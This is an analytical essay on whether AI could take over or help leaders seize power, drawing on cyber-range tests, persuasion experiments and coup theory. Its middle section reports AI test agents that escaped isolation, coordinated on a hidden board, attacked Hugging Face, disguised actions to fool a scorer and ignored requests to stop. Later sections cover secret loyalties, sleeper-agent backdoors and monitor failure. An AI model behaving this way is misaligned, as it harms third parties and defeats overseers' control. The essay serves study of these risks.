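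Even loyal defenders may fail together if they depend on the same model. Suppose ten AI monitors check an agent's work and each misses half of all attacks. If their mistakes are independent, about one attack in 1,000 gets past all ten. But if all ten are copies of one model, and 5 percent of attacks exploit a flaw that makes every copy miss them, at least 5 percent of attacks will succeed, however many copies are added. Monitors from different developers would be safer if their training didn't give them the same flaw.

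The outcome also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. In software, a defending AI can find and fix a flaw within hours, although hospitals and power companies may take months to install the repair. In biology, the attacker may need only one success, while defenders have to make vaccines or masks and get them to billions of people. Lee's bottlenecks apply to defenders too, since faster thinking won't build a vaccine factory overnight. A thousand friendly superintelligences might therefore be unable to stop a single hostile one in time, unless people had already stockpiled protective equipment.

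Other AI systems are the strongest check on a lone rogue system when they are about as capable as it is, come from different developers and do what people ask. This check does little against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rival AIs could stop one another from ruling the world while every company that uses them replaces its workers with AI.

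## What tests and incidents show about the abilities a takeover would need

Researchers can test some of the abilities a takeover would need, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and doing physical work, but they can't test a takeover itself. Each test measures one ability under conditions its designers chose. A high score is weaker evidence of real-world ability if the test left out defenses that would normally stop an attacker. Low scores from older models may not apply to current ones.

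### Breaking into computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, tests a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

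The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, security staff might notice an attacker who got stuck at step 22 and close the way in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI also spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

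*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how models given only a goal formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs.

Zero Energy had automatic protection software but still no security staff, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and some of the network's normal protections. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

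In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' new behaviour suggests they can do more than the test revealed.

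Observers also disagree about whether AI's hacking ability has jumped. *The AI Security Landscape*, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum published before the Zero Energy results, argues that recent gains follow a long-term trend. That trend is very fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Defenders can prepare for steady growth more easily than for a jump, but only if they expect the growth to continue.

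These results weaken the view that AI will lack the hacking skills for a takeover. However, AI systems would also have to keep control after people noticed them. A company can disconnect its network, rebuild it and replace every password. The attackers would have to survive such responses in many places at once, including military networks, and these ranges don't test that.

### Persuading people

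*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations in total. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a person. In the largest of these experiments, a typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

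The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited about the top tenth to compete against AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

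| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters who had lost to an AI still lost after coaching in which they practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

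The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It produced about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

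A skeptic can reasonably conclude that AI's advantage is researching and writing quickly without tiring, rather than superhuman insight into people. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But outside an experiment, AI would not need to write slowly, and it could talk to millions of people repeatedly.

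AI's success against trained people makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion less plausible but doesn't refute it. The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and people sacrifice very little when they change their minds about a policy or give away part of a £1 bonus.

Getting people to obey is much harder than changing their opinions. An officer who helps an AI seize power risks prison, can ask colleagues for advice and may have orders to do the opposite. In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. An AI might need only a few helpers with access to the right buildings or computers, though, so a low success rate could be enough. But people who refuse may tell others. If one person in 100 agreed to help and one in ten reported the approach, the AI could expect ten reports for every recruit.

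### Copying itself and staying online

An escaped AI would be hard to stop if it could run copies of itself on computers its developers didn't control. It would have to obtain its own weights, rent or steal computing power, find money to pay for it and keep the copies running. AISI tests such tasks separately. Its Frontier AI Trends Report found that the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to be able to replicate themselves under real conditions.

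One reason for caution is that an escape requires every stage to work. If it had four stages and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, the model would complete all four only 13% of the time. Some stages might also be harder than others, and models could be failing the ones that matter most. But a model that could try many times without anyone noticing would need to succeed only once.

Models have become much better at hacking since 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. But a large model still needs specialised hardware, and few places have enough of it, as Nintil pointed out. A takeover would also require copies to survive while companies and governments searched for them, which AISI's component tasks don't test.

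### Making biological weapons

Several takeover scenarios involve an engineered disease. The best experimental evidence about laboratory skills comes from a mid-2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, which randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

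Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so chance could easily explain the difference. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the AI models of 2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled a beginner's small chance of success.

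The result fits Timothy Lee's point about tacit knowledge, since a person can read perfect instructions and still handle the samples badly. But the trial used models older than Mythos Preview and Astra, and it tested only beginners. An AI trying to make a weapon might recruit a trained scientist, who would already have the manual skills and might need help only with planning. The trial wasn't designed to measure how much AI would help such a person. Even a working pathogen wouldn't be enough for a takeover while the AI still depended on people.

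### Acting in the physical world

AI can affect the physical world by controlling machines that are already connected to a network. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos passed in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. But sabotaging a plant is much easier than running one, and a takeover would eventually require AI systems to run many of them.

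Robots could do that work, but there are far too few of the right kind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, and most repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with more than three billion human workers in the world.

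Most evidence about robots' reliability comes from their manufacturers. Figure AI, an American company, reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours. That is a respectable record for one simple task, but each power line repair presents a different situation. Even a robot that performs 1,000 actions a day with 99% reliability makes about ten mistakes a day, which a person currently has to fix.

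AI systems could pay or threaten people to do physical work for them, but those people could refuse. Of the abilities in this section, physical work is the one AI is furthest from doing without people.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents 898 very difficult hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

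Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became the main coordinator and gave out hundreds of jobs. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it had taken over the work of the agent that set up the board when that agent's computing budget was running out.

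About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their problems, but expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them attacked to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mistaken about the scoring, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

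The attack faded on 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days later, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Meanwhile, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, and they gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

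Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face was a real company with people who could respond, and the agents still got in. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed Zero Energy every time. However, a more persistent internal model did most of the damage. Some real networks are probably easier targets than Zero Energy, as Haigh suspects. Agents may also achieve more together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even running for a long time.

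AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

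### Negligence or warning shot?

Newport blames the attack on negligence. He compares it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He argues that millions of programmers use agents with few problems, and that OpenAI created the danger by removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such experiments.

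There is good evidence that OpenAI was negligent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what the agents' activity meant.

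But negligence explains only how the agents got their opportunity, not how hundreds of them organised themselves and broke into another company. Newport blames the recklessness on OpenAI's and Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence, yet AISI isn't trying to build superintelligence and its agents also got out of hand. One of his readers argues that companies have to test what unsupervised agents can do, because competitors and criminals will use them either way.

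Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column from July, criticises people who dismissed the attack on the social network Bluesky. Some called it a marketing stunt, while others said agents have no intentions or the models had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that a company whose data has been stolen won't care whether the thief was sentient. He also argues that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

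These are good replies, but they don't answer Newport, who wrote his essay later and makes none of those arguments. He accepts that the attack was real and harmful, and he wants the companies restrained, but he disagrees with the alarmed observers about what such attacks could lead to.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who also wrote the biological anchors report, gives the most alarming answer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by early 2027. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems that monitor them. If the company kept handing work over to AI, the agents might gain control of its research, and by then governments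 and armies could depend on its models.

The attack does make part of this story more believable. Karnofsky had to assume that many AI systems would coordinate, and here hundreds did so without anyone arranging it. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own problems to gather information for the group. Others wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway.

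The agents were much less impressive as conspirators. They got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and most of the attack's leaders disappeared when their computing budgets ran out or their tests ended. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, but these were small trials meant to fool the scoring program. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity from people if they had tried. We can't tell from the incident whether she is right, because OpenAI was paying so little attention that the agents hardly needed to hide.

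Her 50% also isn't measured on a clear scale. It reflects how much more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive the agents were than earlier ones, and she expects their abilities to grow quickly too. But the remaining half includes staying hidden from people who now know what to look for, controlling a company's research and overcoming armed forces. A reader of her essay lists several ways an AI might take over, from persuasion to robots and biological weapons, and doubts that most of them will be available within six months. Another reader points out that she expects only the hidden operation by then, and any takeover later.

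The limited damage is only weak evidence for Newport's view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A group trying to do harm might have caused much more damage. It would also have given Hugging Face a stronger reason to shut everything down, and nobody knows how well the agents would have coped with a shutdown.

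The table compares the best evidence for each ability with what a takeover would still require.

| Ability | Best evidence | What a takeover would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Two models solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, without human defenders | Keeping control of many defended networks, including military ones, after discovery |
| Persuasion | AI beat elite debaters and canvassers in written conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, but most of the effect faded | Obedience from people who risk a great deal and hear opposing arguments |
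| Self-replication | Models from 2025 passed over 60% of simplified component tasks | Copies that keep running on suitable hardware while people search for them |
| Biological weapons | AI models from mid-2025 didn't measurably help beginners finish laboratory work | A working weapon, and a way to gain control by using or threatening to use it |
| Physical work | Models disrupted a simulated industrial system, while humanoid robots have done simple factory tasks | Robots that can run and repair power stations and chip factories, or people who will do it for the AI |
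| Coordination | About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | Secret cooperation over months or years against people who are looking for it |

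## The case that AI could let leaders seize or keep power

Presidents and generals already command institutions, but the people in those institutions can refuse orders. The case that leaders could use AI to seize or keep power starts from people's ability to refuse.

### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can collect taxes, guard the palace and arrest opponents alone. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a theory of government on this fact. They distinguish the "selectorate", everyone with a say in who rules, from the "winning coalition", the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. A president may need about half the voters, while a military dictator may need only a few hundred officers and officials. A ruler can buy the support of a few hundred people with cash and privileges, but winning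 over millions takes policies that benefit much of the country. People therefore tend to be better off under a ruler who needs the support of many of them.

Members of a small coalition also have more to lose by switching sides. Let *R* be the money a ruler shares out each year, *W* the number of people in the winning coalition and *S* the number in the selectorate. Each member of the coalition gets *R*/*W*. A rival may promise members a place in his own coalition, but once in power he can choose whomever he likes. If he chooses at random, a member who helped him can expect:

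(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

Suppose a ruler shares out $1 billion and the selectorate has 100,000 members. If he needs the support of 1,000 of them, each gets $1 million a year, and switching sides would reduce that to $10,000 on average. If he needs 50,000, each gets $20,000, and switching would only halve that on average.

By this reasoning, a ruler who replaced most of his coalition with AI would have fewer people to satisfy, and those who remained would be more loyal. But the theory assumes that coalition members are interchangeable. The few engineers who could repair the ruler's AI or switch it off might be very hard to replace, so they could demand a lot from him.

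During a coup, soldiers also have to guess what other soldiers will do. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied hundreds of coup attempts around the world and interviewed people involved in Ghana's. He argues that most officers care less about who rules than about avoiding a war within the army and not ending up on the losing side. Each officer therefore supports the side he expects the others to support. Plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they often head for the radio station. Coups by top commanders, whom other officers expect to succeed, have worked about twice as often as coups from the lowest ranks.

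The same expectations can defeat a coup. In February 1981, Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint and sent tanks into Valencia. That night King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered commanders to defend the constitution. The coup had collapsed by the next day without a battle.

### Machines that don't refuse

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove leaders' dependence on other people to seize or keep power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. A robot soldier would follow whichever orders its training and software put first, regardless of which side was winning.

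A plot becomes much easier to hide as the number of people it needs falls. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − q)^n

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody refuses if *q* is 1% | If *q* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | almost none |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |

Real plotters don't act independently. In Singh's account, they watch one another, so one refusal can set off many others, or everyone may go along because everyone else seems to. But the table shows why machines wouldn't have to replace everybody. If one operator could direct 25 armed drones, a force of 500 would need only 20 people, and a plot that would almost certainly have come out with 500 people might stay secret.

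### An AI workforce loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues describe three features of advanced AI that make coups more likely. One is that the head of an institution could have a workforce of AI systems that obey him above everyone else. They don't expect this by default, because the public, the courts and many engineers will want government AI to follow the law. But a head of state has legitimate authority and can push for more. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

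That gap would be hard to close. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system would have to act on one view or the other. A system that always deferred to the president would help him carry out a coup, and one that always deferred to a committee of judges could let the judges carry one out. The system might also lack the facts needed to tell whether an order was legal.

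To help a leader seize or keep power, AI has to be roughly as capable as the people it replaces. A robot that replaces a soldier has to move around buildings, search people and make arrests, which no robot can yet do reliably. Much of a civil servant's work is reading files and deciding cases, which AI could do long before it became superintelligent. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office that can examine only 1% of companies has to choose them carefully. With AI, it could examine all of them and let the president decide which violations to prosecute.

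### Secret loyalties

If the law or public opinion prevents AI from being openly loyal to one leader, someone could make it secretly loyal. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is best placed to do this. Once AI systems had replaced his engineers, he could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, including the systems that design weapons. An army might then test its new robots thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the company head would have planted the loyalty years before the army bought them.

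Researchers have trained language models to have simple hidden behaviours and objectives. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data.

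These experiments make secret loyalties plausible but also show that auditors can find them. A trigger that depends on a date is far simpler than loyalty to a person, which would require a system to recognise his orders, pass every test and wait for a suitable moment. Davidson and colleagues accept that with today's methods it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They worry that AI will replace the people who would notice, and that the leading company will know much more about hiding loyalties than its auditors know about finding them. The system might need no more cunning than a good human spy, but the company might need a large lead in AI research to hide the loyalty from every auditor.

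### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The remaining danger is that a few people might have sole use of AI systems that are better than everyone else at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. This danger would exist even if no government or army had adopted AI. If all sides had such systems, they could keep one another in check.

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies, and fewer people within each company, to have access to the most capable AI. Rising costs will leave fewer companies that can afford to train leading models, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security. Many researchers inside these companies now use the newest models because their work requires it, but if AI did the research, only executives might still have access. Developers already use models internally for months before release, and when *AI-enabled coups* came out,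 no law required them to disclose what those models could do.

Of the three dangers, exclusive access requires the most capable AI, because the systems have to be better than whatever opponents use. But they need a large advantage in only one or two important fields. A system that could break into every army's computers would be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else.

### Three routes to power

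Davidson and colleagues then describe how these dangers could lead to a seizure of power. In a military coup, someone gains control of robots and drones that the armed forces already use. He may be their lawful commander, the beneficiary of a secret loyalty, or a hacker. He doesn't need to control all of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A hacker might be able to take over many systems at once if they shared the same flaws, which could happen if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry.

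AI could also help plotters who had no robots. Suppose most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few generals hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup has the army's support. This would serve the same purpose as seizing the radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer would get a private message from a source they trust. The plotters would need good hacking and a widely used product, but not superintelligence.

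Someone could instead build a private force. In one scenario, a company uses AI to automate all its work, invent new technology and build factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny armed drones. This route requires the most capable AI, and it would face all the delays that Timothy Lee describes, from permits to physical tests. A head of state could do it more easily, by presenting the force as a personal guard and paying for it from the defence budget.

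An elected leader might not need force, at least at first. He could use his office to weaken the courts, the electoral commission and other checks on his power, which political scientists call backsliding. AI could find legal loopholes for him, write his propaganda, watch his opponents and replace officials who might refuse orders or go to the press. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president with sole access to superhuman political advice who wins landslide elections, stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and rules by emergency decree.

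That story relies heavily on persuasion. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI can shift opinions, but most of the effect faded within months, and nobody in the experiments argued for the other side. The administrative part is easier to believe, because it requires competent office work and a leader who is already willing to break norms.

### Power that concentrates without a coup

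Hadshar now gives as much attention to changes that don't involve seizing power. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she describes how economic dependence and damage to public understanding could leave a small group in charge while elections continue.

If AI could do all valuable work, people would lose the leverage of being able to withhold their labour, and the owners of AI could turn money into power much faster. Today, a billionaire who wants to expand an organisation has to find people who have the right skills, are willing to do the job and can work together. With such AI, he could buy more chips and run more copies instead.

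Public understanding matters because people can resist only what they notice. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that everyone will need AI to decide what deserves attention. She worries less about the average voter's information than about journalists and the Supreme Court, because bias in the AI they use could weaken an important check on power. Qureshi doubts that people would trust AI for information about its owners. Hadshar replies that people learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that obviously terrible AI would be less dangerous because people would stop using it.

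In Hadshar's example, Americans still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI from a few large companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments. People are getting richer and have little reason to complain. A few company owners decide foreign policy and where to invest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence, but in their account it can end with no human in charge, whereas Hadshar's owners remain in control.

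The obvious difficulty is that nearly everyone would lose from this, including many rich and powerful people. Hadshar accepts that AI might help the majority organise and defend its interests. But she doesn't expect high stakes alone to make people sensible, because she thinks they haven't before. She says that if AI never advanced beyond today's systems, she would worry about only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

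Her example assumes that voters who can still remove a government won't vote to keep some control over AI. That is plausible while incomes rise, but payments that depend on the goodwill of a few owners would be an obvious election issue.

### Regimes that could last for millions of years

Regimes change when dictators die, heirs want different things or officials become corrupt, and an enemy or a revolt eventually ends most of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove nearly all these causes of change. A ruler's goals could be stored digitally, AI systems could carry them out after his death, and other AI systems could check that they were still following those goals. They conclude that an institution run this way could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly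 trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible but don't say that it is likely.

Digital storage is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its founding instructions, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and restores any damaged copy every year from the version most copies share. It loses the original only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 82 million in any given year.

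It is much harder to give AI systems the goal of following the instructions and to get them to interpret those instructions correctly in situations the founder never imagined. A mistake in the original training would be present in every copy, so comparing copies wouldn't reveal it. The argument therefore assumes that developers can solve the alignment problem. If they can't, the regime might last only until its AI systems took control.

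Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that the institution has enough power to fend off outsiders, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. The ruler of a single country would not have that protection. Hadshar makes a point similar to Qureshi's, noting that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union fell behind rivals that ran their economies differently. She thinks a regime might escape this pressure if it dominated the world, or if several powers divided the world and had AI systems enforce the agreement forever, though she isn't sure the technology for that will ever exist.

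A dictator who only wanted to stay in office for life would need none of this. The argument is relevant to how bad a successful seizure of power could be, but has little bearing on how likely one is.

### How fast are armed forces automating?

Many people doubt that armies would let machines control their weapons quickly enough for any of this to happen soon. Armies buy equipment slowly and have strong reasons to worry about robots that someone could hack or misdirect. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition will push armies to automate anyway, particularly if AI speeds up weapons research, and that a war or the threat of one would make them less careful.

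Recent events support part of this reply. In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command dates from 2019, and that drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

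Drones in Ukraine may already be choosing targets without human approval. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from the summer of 2026. A Ukrainian developer, describing his own product, said that ten drones lost their communications link and then found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. In Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone killed three civilians. Ukrainian commanders concluded from the wreckage that nobody had been steering it, because it carried a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna.

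Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapon". For a coup, the degree of autonomy matters less than how many people have to cooperate. A drone that picks its own target still needs people to arm, launch and repair it. It can kill government officials, but it can't run a ministry or guard a crowd of prisoners. Today's drones therefore reduce the number of soldiers a coup would need, but don't bring it close to zero.

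Davidson and colleagues propose rules to keep that number high. Different officers would command separate groups of autonomous weapons, several companies would supply them, and human soldiers would handle any uprising at home. The new command goes somewhat against this advice because it would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. But its job is to build and supply drones, and it wouldn't necessarily command all of them in the field.

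The Pentagon's safeguards are weak. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and none of this shows that anyone plans to misuse them. But if no one monitors a system after deployment, the Pentagon is unlikely to discover that it has a secret loyalty.

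### Rivals with AI of their own

A plotter's opponents will have AI too. Legislators could use it to examine a president's orders, and officers could use it to check whether a coup really had the army's support. Davidson and colleagues agree that this would help, and recommend that companies share their best systems with legislatures, courts, auditors and the public wherever it is safe. They worry that one group's AI will get too far ahead of everyone else's.

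A group's advantage over its rivals depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of its lead. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month lead makes a group's software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals'. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would make it about 100 times as efficient. Rivals are therefore a good check on the leading group at today's pace, but they might not be during an intelligence explosion.

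The newest hacking models are evidence for both sides. GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into the hardest network AISI has built, so it is more plausible than it was in April 2025 that a small group could attack many systems at once. But no public test covers military networks, and controlling a weapon is harder than breaking into an office computer. Several companies' models also reached similar levels within months of one another, so any one group has had little chance so far to get exclusive access to these capabilities.

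Developers have also restricted access to these models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to its own staff and selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend for defence, though it also let a private company decide who would get protection first.

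### Refusals by developers and models

Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing to cooperate, and AI developers or their models might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to obey the law and reject requests that could help someone seize power, and to write similar limits into government contracts. A president couldn't change those contract terms alone.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this idea. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of these designations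 as unlawful and unconstitutional. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to Fortune (2026).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind it, unlike the one in Lin's case, doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intent. The government cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

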